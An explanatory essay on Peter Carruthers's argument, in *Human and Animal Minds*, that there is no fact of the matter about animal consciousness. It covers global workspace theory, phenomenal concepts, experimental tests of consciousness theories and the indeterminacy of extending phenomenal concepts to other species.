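# Peter Carruthers's argument that there is no fact of the matter about animal consciousness

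## What the book asks, and why it identifies consciousness with global broadcasting

*Human and Animal Minds: The Consciousness Questions Laid to Rest* (Oxford University Press, 2019), by Peter Carruthers, a philosopher of mind at the University of Maryland, is about phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of a mental state. Philosophers call a state phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone smells burning hair or has a toothache. Philosophers and biologists disagree about which nonhuman animals, if any, have such states.

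Carruthers argues that phenomenal consciousness in humans is fine-grained perceptual or bodily information that the brain makes available, all at once, to its systems for memory, reasoning, decision-making and report. He concludes that no fact makes it true or false that a monkey or a bee is phenomenally conscious.

Carruthers argues that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are conscious, which is different from saying that they are not conscious or that we cannot find out. In *The problem of animal consciousness*, slides for a workshop at New York University, Carruthers (2017) told people to stop asking the question, but "not because they aren't". He asked his audience to suppose that they knew everything about the systems inside a chicken, a salmon or a honey bee, and how those systems function. An agnostic would say that one further fact might still be hidden. Carruthers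 says that there would be nothing more to know, and that calling the chicken conscious would only add a classification. In a later blog post, *The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), he allows that anyone may fix a boundary by choosing some degree of resemblance to the human case, but he calls this a stipulation and not a discovery. In a review of *Human and Animal Minds*, Villena writes that there is "no empirical way to decide this question". That is true on Carruthers's view, but an agnostic could also agree with it, so it is a weaker claim than his.

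### What he grants to animals, and what he used to think

Much of the disagreement about animal consciousness comes from the word "conscious", which has at least four uses. *Consciousness Problems*, a post Carruthers wrote to introduce the book, distinguishes them. A creature is conscious when it is awake. It is conscious of a thing when it perceives that thing. A mental state is access-conscious when reasoning, decision making, verbal report and long-term memory can draw on it. A state is phenomenally conscious when it feels like something to be in it. A creature can be conscious in one sense but not another. For example, a dreamer has vivid experiences while asleep, and a sleepwalker steers round the furniture without, on Carruthers's view, any conscious experience of it.

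He grants that almost all animals wake and sleep and perceive their surroundings, and he thinks many also have states that are access-conscious to some significant degree. So evidence that a fish is alert, or that it sees the net, doesn't help answer whether it is phenomenally conscious.

Carruthers earlier gave a different answer. In 2000 he defended a higher-order theory, on which a perceptual state becomes phenomenally conscious through its relation to thoughts about one's own mental states. In his version, the state only has to be available to a system that could produce such a thought, and this availability gives the state a second content. In his example, an experience of red represents red over there and also represents itself as an experience of red over there. He therefore called the view a "dual-content theory" in *HOP over FOR, HOT theory*. The theory requires an animal to be able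 to represent its own experiences as experiences, and in *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much* Carruthers accepted that many non-human animals are unlikely to have phenomenally conscious ones.

He gave the theory up in *In Defence of First-Order Representationalism* (2017), where he defends theories that need no second content, including the psychologist Bernard Baars's workspace theory, against his own earlier attack. The change did not lead him to replace his "probably not" with a "yes" for a great many species. In the comments under *Consciousness Problems*, he writes that he used to assume a theory of this kind would make phenomenal consciousness widespread among animals, but he now thinks this does not follow.

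### Why he starts with a theory

Some philosophers, the best known of whom is Michael Tye, think that we can settle which animals are conscious without first deciding what consciousness is. Tye relies on a rule he takes from Newton, that the same effects have the same causes unless there is reason to think otherwise. A noxious stimulus makes people feel pain, and the pain makes them behave in a certain way. If an animal behaves in the same way after the same stimulus, we may infer that it feels pain too, unless we find a "defeater", a reason to believe that the animal's behavior has a different cause.

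According to Jonathan Simon's review of *Human and Animal Minds*, Carruthers replies that the rule is useful only after we know which human behaviours conscious perception causes. Unconscious perception guides a lot of what people do. The dorsal visual stream, for instance, is a pathway that steers the hand towards a cup without contributing to what the person consciously sees. If an animal reaches accurately for a piece of fruit, we can't apply the rule until we know whether conscious or unconscious perception guides human reaching, and rival theories of consciousness disagree about that.

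The philosopher Jonathan Birch reaches a similar verdict on Tye in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2020). He points out that learned avoidance, which in people often involves an unpleasant experience, also occurs in rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain and in a nematode worm with 302 neurons. Tye needs defeaters to keep such cases from automatically counting as pain. But deciding what counts as a defeater (does the lack of a cortex?) takes some background theory of what consciousness requires.

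Birch proposes a "theory-light" approach that does not require a finished theory of the human case. It assumes only that conscious perception of a stimulus makes a cluster of cognitive abilities easier to exercise on that stimulus. One candidate is trace conditioning, in which a person learns that a puff of air to the eye follows a tone after a gap of a second or so. Experiments suggest that people learn this only when they are aware of how the tone and puff are related. Other candidates are rapidly relearning a cue whose meaning has been reversed and learning across two senses, though the evidence on the last is mixed. Researchers would then look for the whole cluster in an animal such as the bee, and test whether masking (hiding a stimulus by closely following it with another) disables these abilities together while leaving simpler learning intact.

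This approach would avoid the demand for a complete theory, but it is less clear that it answers Carruthers's argument. Birch wants to infer consciousness as the best explanation of the pattern, which assumes that the pattern is evidence of some further fact. Carruthers could accept every result as a discovery about how bee minds work without accepting that inference.

In the comments on Carruthers's post, the philosopher Kristin Andrews objected that researchers already presume monkeys are conscious, because part of the evidence for theories of human consciousness comes from monkeys. Carruthers replied with the example of experiments in which each eye receives a different image and what one sees alternates between the two. Face-selective cells in a monkey's prefrontal cortex are active only while the face is the dominant image, even if the monkey just watches. This shows that similar activity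 in people is not just preparation for a response. Carruthers says the experiment requires a monkey that perceives, but is useful whether or not the monkey's perception is phenomenally conscious.

### How the workspace works

Baars proposed the global workspace theory in the 1980s. In his model, as the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene (2026) summarised it in a lecture, many specialised processors work in parallel on tasks such as recognising faces or locating objects. At any moment, a single coalition of them sends its outputs to a workspace of limited capacity. Dehaene and his fellow neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux turned this model into a hypothesis about neurons. Dehaene sets out the current version in his section of *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues), a joint paper by defenders of five theories.

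A glance at a busy street sets off many processors, most of which work unconsciously, and their outputs compete because the workspace deals with one content at a time. Attention amplifies some of these signals from the top down. If an amplified signal crosses a threshold, activity spreads suddenly through a network of neurons with long fibres, in the prefrontal and parietal cortex among other places, and sustains itself for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. Dehaene calls this ignition. A signal that stays below the threshold dies away. The ignited network broadcasts the content to distant parts of the brain, where the consumer systems, such as those for memory, planning, reasoning and speech, can all use it. Other contents have to wait, which explains the attentional blink, in which people often miss the second of two targets that appear in quick succession.

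Carruthers accepts this picture but restricts it. In *The Global Workspace*, the second post of his series, he adds that attention is necessary for broadcasting but not sufficient, since some signals are too faint to cross the threshold even with attention. More importantly, he holds that only part of what the workspace broadcasts has a feel of its own. When someone says "You are welcome in my home", the listener's brain broadcasts the meaning together with the timbre, accent and loudness of the voice. He thinks the meaning may affect what the experience is like, but that the experience itself consists only of the fine-grained sound. Philosophers call such detail nonconceptual content because it is finer than the concepts a person has for it. For example, people see many more shades of red than they could sort or name. Carruthers therefore identifies phenomenal consciousness with globally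 broadcast nonconceptual content.

Carruthers's favorite evidence comes from experiments that hold the stimulus fixed. An experimenter flashes a word or shape so briefly that people notice it on about half the trials, then compares brain activity when they notice it and when they don't. The activity is global when people notice the stimulus and otherwise stays local. Dehaene describes a similar result in macaques trained to report a barely visible dot. Visual areas responded strongly to the dot whether or not the monkeys reported it, while prefrontal neurons became strongly active when the monkeys reported a dot, even on trials without one.

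Carruthers says that such results establish a correlation between broadcasting and consciousness. To conclude that broadcasting is consciousness, he relies on the philosophical premise that experience has no non-physical properties. Someone who believes in such properties can accept all the neuroscience and still ask which brain events those properties attach to.

### Four conditions, and which theories meet them

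The book's case against rival theories depends on four conditions that any theory of phenomenal consciousness has to meet. Simon lists them as follows.

- **Fineness of grain.** People can consciously tell apart more than they have concepts for, apart from pointing concepts such as "that shade".
- **Ubiquity of unconscious perception.** Unconscious perception is widespread, even in the ventral visual system, the pathway that deals with recognising objects.
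- **Hard-problem aptness.** Conscious states must be the kind of state that gives rise to the "hard problem", the puzzle of why brain activity should come with any feeling. One must be able to think of them in such a way that it seems conceivable for the brain to be the same and the feeling different.
- **All-or-nothing.** A mental state, at least in a human being, is either conscious or it is not.

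Michel (2021), reviewing *Human and Animal Minds*, explains the last condition by noting that a man can be kind of bald, but no figure is kind of a triangle. Carruthers thinks the concept of phenomenal consciousness is like the concept of a triangle in this respect. Experiences can still vary in strength. A person can be conscious of a dim light, but it is hard to make sense of someone only partly having an experience of a light. Carruthers writes that even the faintest experience is definitely like something to undergo. Ignition fits this well because it too either happens or does not, although Simon notes that even a step change in neural activity is gradual on a fine enough timescale.

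Carruthers argues that three rival theories fail every condition except fineness of grain. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, which comes in degrees. Birch remarks that the theory extends consciousness to photodiodes and leaves some doubt about where unconscious perception would fit. Björn Merker's theory places consciousness in the midbrain. Its critics cite blindsight, in which people with a damaged primary visual cortex but an intact midbrain guess correctly about things they report not seeing.

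Carruthers takes Ned Block's theory more seriously than any other competitor. Block holds that we experience more than we can report, and that the rest is held in a fragile short-term memory outside the workspace. People do feel that they see a whole scene in detail, and a cue given after the scene has gone can help them retrieve an item they would otherwise have lost. Carruthers replies that they consciously see the gist of the scene and a few items in it, and that the late cue brings a further item into consciousness for the first time. He can also use the hard-problem condition against Block, since content outside the workspace isn't available to the systems people use to puzzle over their experience. Simon accepts that condition as a way to fix what the theories are about, but denies that it rules out Block's theory, because a concept may pick out a brain structure that none of its users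 had in mind, and for all we know that structure is the fragile memory.

This leaves the higher-order theories. David Rosenthal's version requires an actual thought about each conscious state. It satisfies three of the four conditions but fails on fineness of grain, because thoughts consist of concepts and experience is finer-grained than our concepts. Carruthers's old dual-content theory satisfies all four, and he now thinks the workspace theory does too. He chooses the workspace theory because it is simpler. It explains the same things without the additional content that the dual-content theory gives every conscious state. But simplicity can decide between the theories only if both satisfy all the conditions, and Carruthers used to think that the workspace theory failed one. He therefore needs his account of how we think about our own experiences to show that broadcasting alone can produce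 the hard problem.

### The state of the evidence

Michel's main empirical objection is that the experiments confound consciousness with task performance, a problem Carruthers does not discuss. Michel considers this more serious than the worry that prefrontal activity reflects only the work of making a report, which he agrees Carruthers answers well. To make a stimulus invisible, experimenters usually weaken the signal it produces until people can hardly discriminate it. They do not weaken the signal in the conscious condition, so people in that condition both see the stimulus and do better at the task. The global activity could therefore be due to better performance rather than consciousness. Only a few studies have matched performance across the two conditions, and Michel thinks we do not know whether the evidence would still favour the workspace if more studies did.

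Carruthers's favourite experiments hold the stimulus fixed, but this controls for less than it seems to. The same flash can produce a stronger signal in the brain on some trials than on others, and people may notice it on just the trials where the signal is stronger.

The largest direct test of the theory came after the book. The Cogitate Consortium brought together defenders of the workspace theory, defenders of integrated information theory and neutral researchers, who agreed beforehand on predictions and on what would count as failure. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people: 120 in functional MRI, 102 in magnetoencephalography (which records the magnetic fields of brain activity) and 34 epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. The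 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, in three orientations, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, while watching for a few rare targets. All the images were clearly visible, and many were irrelevant to the task.

The workspace theorists had predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry the content of experience, that it would ignite briefly when a picture appeared and again when it vanished, and that it would synchronise with the visual areas specialised for that kind of picture. The results were mixed:

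| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Prefrontal cortex carries the content | Electrode recordings there distinguished faces from objects with about 70% accuracy, against over 95% in posterior areas. They carried no detectable information about which individual face or object it was, or about orientation. |
| Ignition at onset and offset | 123 of 655 prefrontal electrodes responded at onset. None showed the predicted pattern of onset and offset together. |
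| Synchrony with visual areas | Absent on the measure agreed in advance, present on an exploratory one. |

The missing response at offset is the most damaging result, because a picture giving way to a blank screen is an obvious change in experience. Weak instruments probably don't explain the absence, since the same methods detected offset responses in visual areas. Integrated information theory did no better overall. Its defenders had predicted that synchrony within the posterior cortex would last as long as the experience, but the researchers did not find this. The consortium declined to name a winner, and a later paper, *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, states that neither central prediction survived intact.

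Workspace theorists replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace* that the study had confirmed ignition at onset, even for pictures irrelevant to the task. They added that it could not test their most central claim, about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because it used only visible stimuli. The reply is fair but incomplete. Ferrante and colleagues chose visible stimuli deliberately, so that a failed prediction could not be blamed on a weak signal. The choice also avoids Michel's confound, but only by omitting the comparison between conscious and unconscious processing that produces it.

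For Carruthers, the missing detail is probably a bigger problem than the missing offset. Ferrante and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex may broadcast only abstract concepts and categories, but on his version of the theory, the feel of an experience is made up of fine detail, not concepts. He could reply that his theory concerns broadcasting rather than any one region, and Dehaene also insists that the workspace extends well beyond the prefrontal cortex. The human recordings may also have missed the detail because they did not include single neurons. Dehaene reports that his collaborators, using arrays of fine electrodes in monkeys, could tell from prefrontal activity which picture the animal had seen. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, describe a further test of both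 theories in monkeys and mice, which should show more about how much perceptual detail the brain broadcasts.

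## How phenomenal concepts are used to answer the hard problem

Even perfect experimental results would not solve the hard problem, which here is the question of why broadcasting should feel like anything. Philosophers have raised this problem with an argument and two thought experiments, and any theory that reduces consciousness to something physical has to answer them.

However much we learn about the brain processes involved in pain, we don't seem to learn why pain feels the way it does. Joseph Levine calls this the explanatory gap. Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like, which suggests that there are facts beyond the physical ones. David Chalmers's zombies are creatures physically and functionally identical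 to us but without experience. We seem able to conceive of them without contradiction, and Chalmers concludes that experience is something additional to the physical.

Carruthers answers with the phenomenal concept strategy, which attributes all three puzzles to the way we think about our experiences. The philosopher Dylan Black credits Brian Loar with largely originating it in the 1990s, in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy* (2020). Carruthers and Veillet defended it against Chalmers in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (2007), well before Carruthers adopted the workspace theory.

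### One experience, two ways of thinking about it

When someone looks at a ripe tomato, her brain broadcasts a representation of its exact shade, and she can use this content to think about the tomato. She can also think about her experience of the tomato, using a concept she would express just by saying "this". Carruthers writes the concept as "this-R", where R stands for red.

She can use this-R without knowing that she has a brain, let alone a global workspace, and no description of her brain, however complete, logically implies that she has this-R. Carruthers and Veillet call such a concept "conceptually isolated". She can therefore think "all that broadcasting could happen without this-R" without contradiction, even though this-R is the broadcast content. Similarly, someone could know the date and time of every event in history and still be unable to work out what time it is now, but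 nobody concludes that "now" refers to a special kind of time.

On this account, Mary gains a new concept when she leaves her room, and with it a true thought she could not have had before. The thought may still be about a physical fact she already knew. Zombies are conceivable because we can apply every physical and functional concept to a creature without settling whether this-R applies. The explanatory gap persists because scientists explain things in one set of concepts, while we use another to pick out what we want them to explain.

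Carruthers and Veillet stress that the strategy is defensive. It removes a reason for thinking that experience isn't physical, but doesn't prove that it is. They also admit that the strategy assumes, controversially, that a mental state can represent something without being conscious. If representation required consciousness, using our concepts to explain our puzzlement would presuppose what is in dispute. They think the assumption is safe because cognitive scientists use representations to explain a great deal without appealing to consciousness.

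### What kind of concept it is

In their reviews of *Human and Animal Minds*, Michel and Simon describe phenomenal concepts differently. Michel calls them "purely recognitional", meaning that a person applies them directly to an experience, without using a description. Simon calls them complex demonstratives, closer to "this perceptual state" than to a bare "this".

Carruthers has held both views. He still defined this-R as a recognitional concept in his 2017 slides, but in The Brains Blog's *3. Reducing the Phenomenal* (2020) he explains why he gave up that definition. A person can only recognise what she has met before, yet Mary can think "So this is what it is like to see color" the first time she sees any. He now follows the philosopher Jesse Prinz in treating phenomenal concepts as "acquaintance-based indexicals", which point at an experience one is having. Simon therefore describes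 Carruthers's current view correctly.

Acquaintance here requires only that the brain broadcast the content to the systems that make judgements. Someone choosing paint may think "this is the color we should paint our living-room walls", and she is acquainted with the colour in the same way as Mary is. Mary's thought differs because she tacitly uses the concept of experience, so that "this" refers to her perceptual state rather than the colour of the wall.

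This change helps explain why Carruthers no longer needs his dual-content theory. In his earlier paper *Phenomenal concepts and higher-order experiences*, he argued that, without qualia, we could have purely recognitional concepts of experience only if experiences also had a higher-order content. Now the thought supplies the reference to experience, so the experience needs no second content.

But a concept that contains the concept of a perceptual state is not completely isolated, so Carruthers can no longer say, as he and Veillet did, that phenomenal concepts have no links to functional or representational ones. This probably does not harm the reply about zombies, because zombies have perceptual states too and, according to Simon, the concept involved does not distinguish conscious perception from unconscious.

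### The zombie's own zombie

Chalmers objected that phenomenal concepts cannot answer the hard problem. If we can conceive of zombies that lack these concepts, then physical facts do not explain why we have them, which leaves a new explanatory gap. If we cannot, then zombies have the concepts too. But Chalmers is right to say that he is conscious, and his zombie twin is surely wrong to say the same. If the twin has the same concepts but not the same knowledge, the concepts cannot explain what we know about our own experience.

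Carruthers and Veillet accept that the twin has the concepts, provided we describe them from the outside, as isolated concepts that someone applies to his own perceptual states. But they say he isn't wrong, because his word "conscious" refers to the functional states he has, not to the experiences he lacks. They compare him to a person in Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, where a different liquid fills the lakes. When that person calls the liquid "water", he isn't making a mistake about H2O.

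Carruthers and Veillet then consider what Chalmers's zombie twin would think. Because his concept "this" is isolated, he can conceive of a zombie version of himself, someone who matches him in every physical and functional respect and yet lacks this. He also finds the story of Mary convincing and complains that science has left something out. The isolation of his concepts explains these thoughts. His feelings can't, because by hypothesis he has none. Since Chalmers has the same kind of concepts and reasons in the same way, Carruthers and Veillet conclude that the isolation of his concepts explains his thoughts too.

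Chalmers could answer that the twin's concepts refer to nothing, so the twin's thoughts about consciousness are false or empty. Carruthers and Veillet think this unlikely, but say the argument would still work, because a concept can help explain what someone does even if it refers to nothing. For example, a child may behave well because he believes Santa is watching.

Carruthers and Veillet distinguish two conclusions. The weaker is that the zombie and Mary arguments give us no reason to believe in non-physical properties, although such properties might still exist. The stronger is that a conscious state is just a perceptual state of the right kind, available for us to think about in this way. Carruthers takes the stronger one, and says that no property in himself remains to be explained. The argument is effective against anyone who infers special properties from the conceivability of zombies,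 but less so against a dualist who claims to be directly aware of them. To go further, Carruthers has to appeal to simplicity and argue that if isolated concepts explain everything people think and say about these properties, we don't need to suppose that the properties exist.

### Denying qualia without denying experience

Carruthers calls his position qualia irrealism. By "qualia" he means intrinsic, irreducibly subjective properties of experience, and he denies that these exist, though he does not deny that pain hurts. In the comments under The Brains Blog's *4. The Negative Semantic Argument*, a reader suggested that he should count as a realist if "qualia" only means the qualitative contents of conscious states. Carruthers agreed, provided that "subjective" means available to the subject. He added that if "qualia" means whatever gives rise to the hard-problem thought experiments, qualia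 are real and are globally broadcast nonconceptual content.

This position is close to the philosopher Keith Frankish's illusionism, the view that phenomenal properties do not exist and that introspection makes us think they do. According to Barcellos (2025), in *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness*, Carruthers rejects the label because illusions arise spontaneously, whereas people come to believe in qualia through reflection and philosophical argument. A stick half in water looks bent to someone who has never thought about optics, but few people worry about qualia before they have heard something like the story of Mary. Carruthers may be underestimating how naturally the belief arises. Barcellos cites psychologists who think that people have an innate disposition to regard mental states as supernatural, though this is not yet a belief in qualia.

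If phenomenal consciousness were an illusion, neither humans nor other animals would have it. Carruthers holds that humans do have it, so he can't settle whether other animals have it by calling it an illusion.

### What should an alien scientist be able to find out?

Eric Thomson, a physicalist who finds the strategy tempting but unsatisfying, challenged Carruthers in the same comments. He imagined alien scientists who start with no concept of subjective experience and study cats until they know every neural and functional fact about them. He argued that a complete theory should enable them to discover that a cat has some sort of experience, though not necessarily what that experience is like. They would then be like Mary before her release, who knows that people experience colours but not what it is like to do so.

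Carruthers replied that a theory can "leave out" experience in two ways. First, learning the theory may not give you the experience, which is true but harmless, since theories aren't supposed to produce experiences. Second, you may still wonder why you should have *this* experience, and the phenomenal concept strategy explains why you can always wonder. Aliens who knew how human concepts work could predict that people would conceive of zombies and find consciousness mysterious. He agreed that the aliens couldn't use the theory to work out whether a cat has states like *this*, but said that this counts against the theory only if one already believes in qualia.

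Thomson answered that one only has to believe that experiences are real, because a complete theory should then include where in the world they occur. He also thought it premature to accept the gap and explain it away. Vitalists, who believed that living things need a non-physical force, once saw a similar gap between chemistry and life, which biologists later closed.

Carruthers's reply works much better for people than for cats. People can think about zombies, and the aliens can explain those thoughts. Cats presumably have no such thoughts, so this part of the theory gives the aliens nothing to look for in a cat. Carruthers can say the aliens have missed nothing only if he has independent grounds for denying that there is a fact about whether the cat is conscious.

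Thomson also pointed out that the phenomenal concept strategy does not supply those grounds, because it is compatible with there being a fact about the cat that we cannot discover. He suspected Carruthers of tacitly assuming verificationism, the view that a claim nobody could test is neither true nor false. Thomson is right that the strategy alone doesn't establish Carruthers's conclusion, and Carruthers and Veillet did not use it to draw any conclusion about animals. Carruthers needs a further claim about what fixes the reference of phenomenal concepts.

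### Does experience tell us how it works?

Black accepts half of the strategy. He agrees that no physical or functional description implies that a creature has experiences, which is enough to explain why zombies are conceivable. But he thinks we can infer some of the functions experience must have from what it is like.

Black first observes that when we try to attend to an experience, we attend instead to the world or our own bodies. He takes this as evidence that most experiences essentially represent something. Nearly all theories of representation, he says, require a "consumer" system that can use what is represented, so the content of experience must be available to such systems. Experience is also unified. The colour, smell and shape of a half-eaten apple on a desk belong to one object, which appears in relation to the desk and the viewer's body. And much of experience is pleasant or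 unpleasant in a way that moves us to act, as hunger moves us to eat. Black concludes that experience presents a continually updated, unified map of a creature in its surroundings, and that this map must be available to the systems that make decisions.

One test case is Galen Strawson's "weather watchers", imaginary creatures that have feelings about the weather but are incapable of any behavior. Black replies that their feelings still affect their later mental states and would dispose them to act if they became able to.

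If Black is right, researchers know something about which functions matter before they study any animal. They could look in a fish or a bee for a system that maintains such a map and uses it to make decisions, and they could give less weight to a lack of speech or self-reflection. Black also thinks they need not solve the hard problem first. They could infer that consciousness is a certain brain process because the two always occur together and the process performs the right functions, much as scientists make other identifications.

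This would be of limited help, because Black says that his conditions are necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. They could rule some animals out but could not show that a bee with the right kind of map is conscious. Carruthers could also object that Black relies on philosophical theories of content, and not just on examining experience, to get from representation to consumer systems. Black concedes that a particular shade of red, taken in isolation, may not seem to have any functional structure, and this-R is a concept of such an experience. His case is stronger for experience as a whole, especially for feelings like hunger, which are hard to imagine without any urge to act.

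### Why higher-order thought still matters

Black's map leaves out the consumer system that matters most to Carruthers's explanation, the one that lets us think about our own mental states. Carruthers thinks that broadcasting explains consciousness, rather than merely accompanying it, because it can account for the hard problem. It can do so only if this system receives the broadcast. A creature whose brain sent the same content only to memory and decision-making could see the tomato and pick it, but it could never think "this-R" or imagine a zombie. In The Brains Blog's *5. The Positive Semantic Argument*, Carruthers says that using a concept like "this-R" takes a mind capable of "explicit, reflective, higher-order thinking about its own nonconceptual states".

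Carruthers has not gone back to his old theory, but he still counts availability to higher-order thought as one of the causal roles that he cannot separate from the states people call "this". A monkey that cannot represent its own experiences fails the old theory's test, but it may still broadcast fine-grained content to memory, reasoning and decision-making. It would then have much of what he identifies with consciousness in people, but not the part that explains why people find consciousness puzzling.

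## Why the theory draws no line among animals

On Carruthers's view, a mental state in an adult human is either phenomenally conscious or not, and the brain either broadcasts a content or doesn't. Many other species seem to have something like a workspace, but it resembles ours to varying degrees. Consciousness has no degrees on his view, so a monkey's experience can't be partly conscious, even if its workspace is partly like ours.

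This mismatch concerns the systems that receive a content, not how the content gets into the workspace. A reader of *The Negative Semantic Argument* pointed out that another species might have the same all-or-nothing dynamic. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on a language model, say that all-or-none entry is a reliable signature of conscious access in both human and animal brains. Carruthers can accept that, because a monkey's brain may ignite as sharply as ours and still send the content to consumer systems quite unlike ours.

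According to Simon, the book's survey of animal cognition finds that evolution has strongly conserved a central workspace across species. Some animals also reason, and some can inhibit an impulse. Metacognition, or thinking about one's own mental states, is much rarer. Carruthers argues that it depends on mind-reading, the ability to attribute mental states to others, and he sees little evidence of mind-reading outside primates. Barcellos adds that only a few species plan and that no known animal has a system for verbal report.

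Each of these labels covers several abilities. In his 2017 slides, Carruthers divides executive function into eight: selecting, rehearsing and inhibiting actions, forming intentions and carrying them out, directing attention, searching memory, and modulating emotion. An animal may be similar to us in some of these and very different in others.

Suppose researchers score three species on three consumer systems, with an adult human at 10 on each. They then combine the scores in two ways. The first gives planning 60% of the weight and the other two systems 20% each. The second gives metacognition 60% and the other two 20% each.

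| Invented species | Planning | Inhibition | Metacognition | Total, planning weighted most | Total, metacognition weighted most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 0 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 6 | 4.4 | 5.6 |

Changing the weighting reverses the order. If a total of 5 were enough for consciousness, A and B would qualify on one weighting and only C on the other. More data wouldn't help, because no one disputes the scores. Real cases would be harder still, since "planning" covers several abilities that someone would have to weight before giving it a single score.

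Some animals might pass on any weighting, as a species that scored 9 on everything would. Carruthers allowed for this in *Comparative psychology without consciousness* (2018). Black reports that Carruthers was happy for scientists to call an animal conscious if it came out as similar enough to us on "any reasonable way of weighting the different components and dimensions", though he thought very few animals, and perhaps none, would meet this standard. His claim that there is no fact of the matter therefore applies to nearly all animals, and how many it covers depends on which weightings are reasonable. If giving metacognition a lot of weight is reasonable, most mammals fail on at least one reasonable weighting. Someone who thought metacognition had little to do with feeling could count many of them as conscious.

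### Three ways to draw a line anyway

Carruthers rejects the idea that animals are conscious to the degree that their workspaces resemble ours. He has already ruled out partly conscious states, but his slides also contain an objection that doesn't rely on that intuition. A scale of consciousness would need a single measure of similarity and a zero point. He thinks there is no such measure for scientists to discover, and we can't work out from human broadcasting how different a mind has to be before it scores zero.

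Carruthers also considers whether phenomenal concepts refer to a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature whether or not anyone has a word for it. People used the word "water" long before chemists discovered that it referred to H2O, and biologists might similarly find the kind that phenomenal concepts refer to in other animals. Simon, who finds this the most plausible proposal, describes two candidates from the book. One is the role of giving a mind a virtual "center", so that many subsystems coordinate their activities around a single set of representations. The other, narrower candidate is the attention-like networks that play this role in animals. Either would leave some borderline cases but make a good many species determinately conscious.

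Carruthers rejects both candidates for the same two reasons. First, centring a mind doesn't explain why people find consciousness puzzling, whereas making contents available to higher-order thought does. Second, people don't use phenomenal concepts as names for natural kinds, a point he takes from the philosopher Saul Kripke. A metal that looks exactly like gold may not be gold, because gold is defined by its atomic structure, but a sensation that feels exactly like pain is pain, whatever its underlying nature.

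The last proposal is a threshold. An animal's state would be conscious if it resembled human broadcasting more than it resembled human unconscious perception. In his slides, Carruthers compares this to defining red as any shade closer to central red than to central yellow. Such a definition depends on the colour chosen for comparison. Yellow sounds sensible because it is red's neighbour, but with blue, orange would count as red, since it is closer to red than to blue. An animal's perception might similarly be closer to our conscious perception than to our unconscious perception and still be very unlike both. Human unconscious processing also varies. It includes the visual control of reaching, habits, sleepwalking and unattended perception, and an animal could resemble some of these and not others. Judging which of two things an animal's mind resembles more also requires a measure of similarity,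 which was already missing.

Ignoring the consumer systems and counting all nonconceptual content as conscious would not help, because standard cases of unconscious perception would then count as conscious. For example, people have nonconceptual content when they look at a masked picture that they don't consciously see.

### The negative semantic argument

After rejecting these proposals, Carruthers argues that nothing else could settle the question. His argument is "negative" because it rests on something our use of phenomenal concepts fails to do. Here is the full argument with its assumptions stated.

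1. In adult humans, phenomenal consciousness is globally broadcast nonconceptual content and nothing more.
2. Phenomenal consciousness is all-or-nothing, so an animal cannot have it to a degree.
3. Animals have states that resemble human broadcast states to different degrees and in different respects.
4. Only the way people use their phenomenal concepts fixes what those concepts refer to.
5. Nothing in that use determines how similar to human broadcasting an animal's states must be, or in which respects.
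6. So nothing makes it true or false that an animal whose states resemble ours only in part is phenomenally conscious.

If consciousness is nothing more than broadcasting, there is no hidden extra property that a fish might have or lack. Carruthers doesn't state the claim that use alone fixes reference as a premise in his blog post, but Simon finds it in the book, where Carruthers writes that what a person's phenomenal concepts apply to depends on how she is disposed to classify things when she uses them. Barcellos reconstructs the reasons for this claim. A person can't defer to an expert about what she means by "this" when she attends to her own experience, as she could defer to a doctor about what "arthritis" covers. And if phenomenal concepts aren't concepts of natural kinds, no underlying essence fixes their reference either.

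This answers Thomson's suspicion that Carruthers is a verificationist. Carruthers argues that there is no fact about whether fish are conscious because nobody has given the concept a meaning that settles whether it applies to them, not because nobody could find out.

On Carruthers's view, people have used phenomenal concepts only for their own experiences, and this use doesn't settle which of many possible ways to extend the concepts to other minds. Suppose, similarly, that the people of a village have always called the river that runs past it the Ash. Explorers then discover that two streams of equal size meet above the village to form the river. The villagers' use of the name doesn't settle whether the northern stream is the Ash, because they only used it downstream, where the question didn't come up. This indeterminacy differs from vagueness, since the northern stream isn't "sort of" the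 Ash in the way that a man with thinning hair is sort of bald. It also differs from ambiguity, since the villagers never gave the name two meanings, as "bank" has two. Simon, who has argued elsewhere that "phenomenally conscious creature" cannot be vague, agrees that it could still be indeterminate in some other way.

David Papineau had suggested something similar in *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002). When a person is in pain, her brain is in a certain neural state, and that state plays a certain functional role. In people, the two go together. As Black reports Papineau's argument, a theory of consciousness cannot choose between them if phenomenal concepts have no inferential links to neural or functional ones. An animal with a different kind of brain might have the role without the neural state.

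Birch (2022), in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, develops this line of thought for "type-B" materialism, which holds that consciousness is physical but that we cannot deduce this from the concepts alone. If this view is right, he finds it hard to avoid concluding that the concept of consciousness is indeterminate between a neural property distinctive to mammals and a functional property that many more animals share. Birds, fish, insects and octopuses would then be indeterminate cases. A monkey would presumably have both properties, so on this version it would definitely be conscious. Carruthers goes further because he thinks that even the functional property splits into many candidates once we look beyond adult humans.

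### Does consciousness have to be all-or-nothing?

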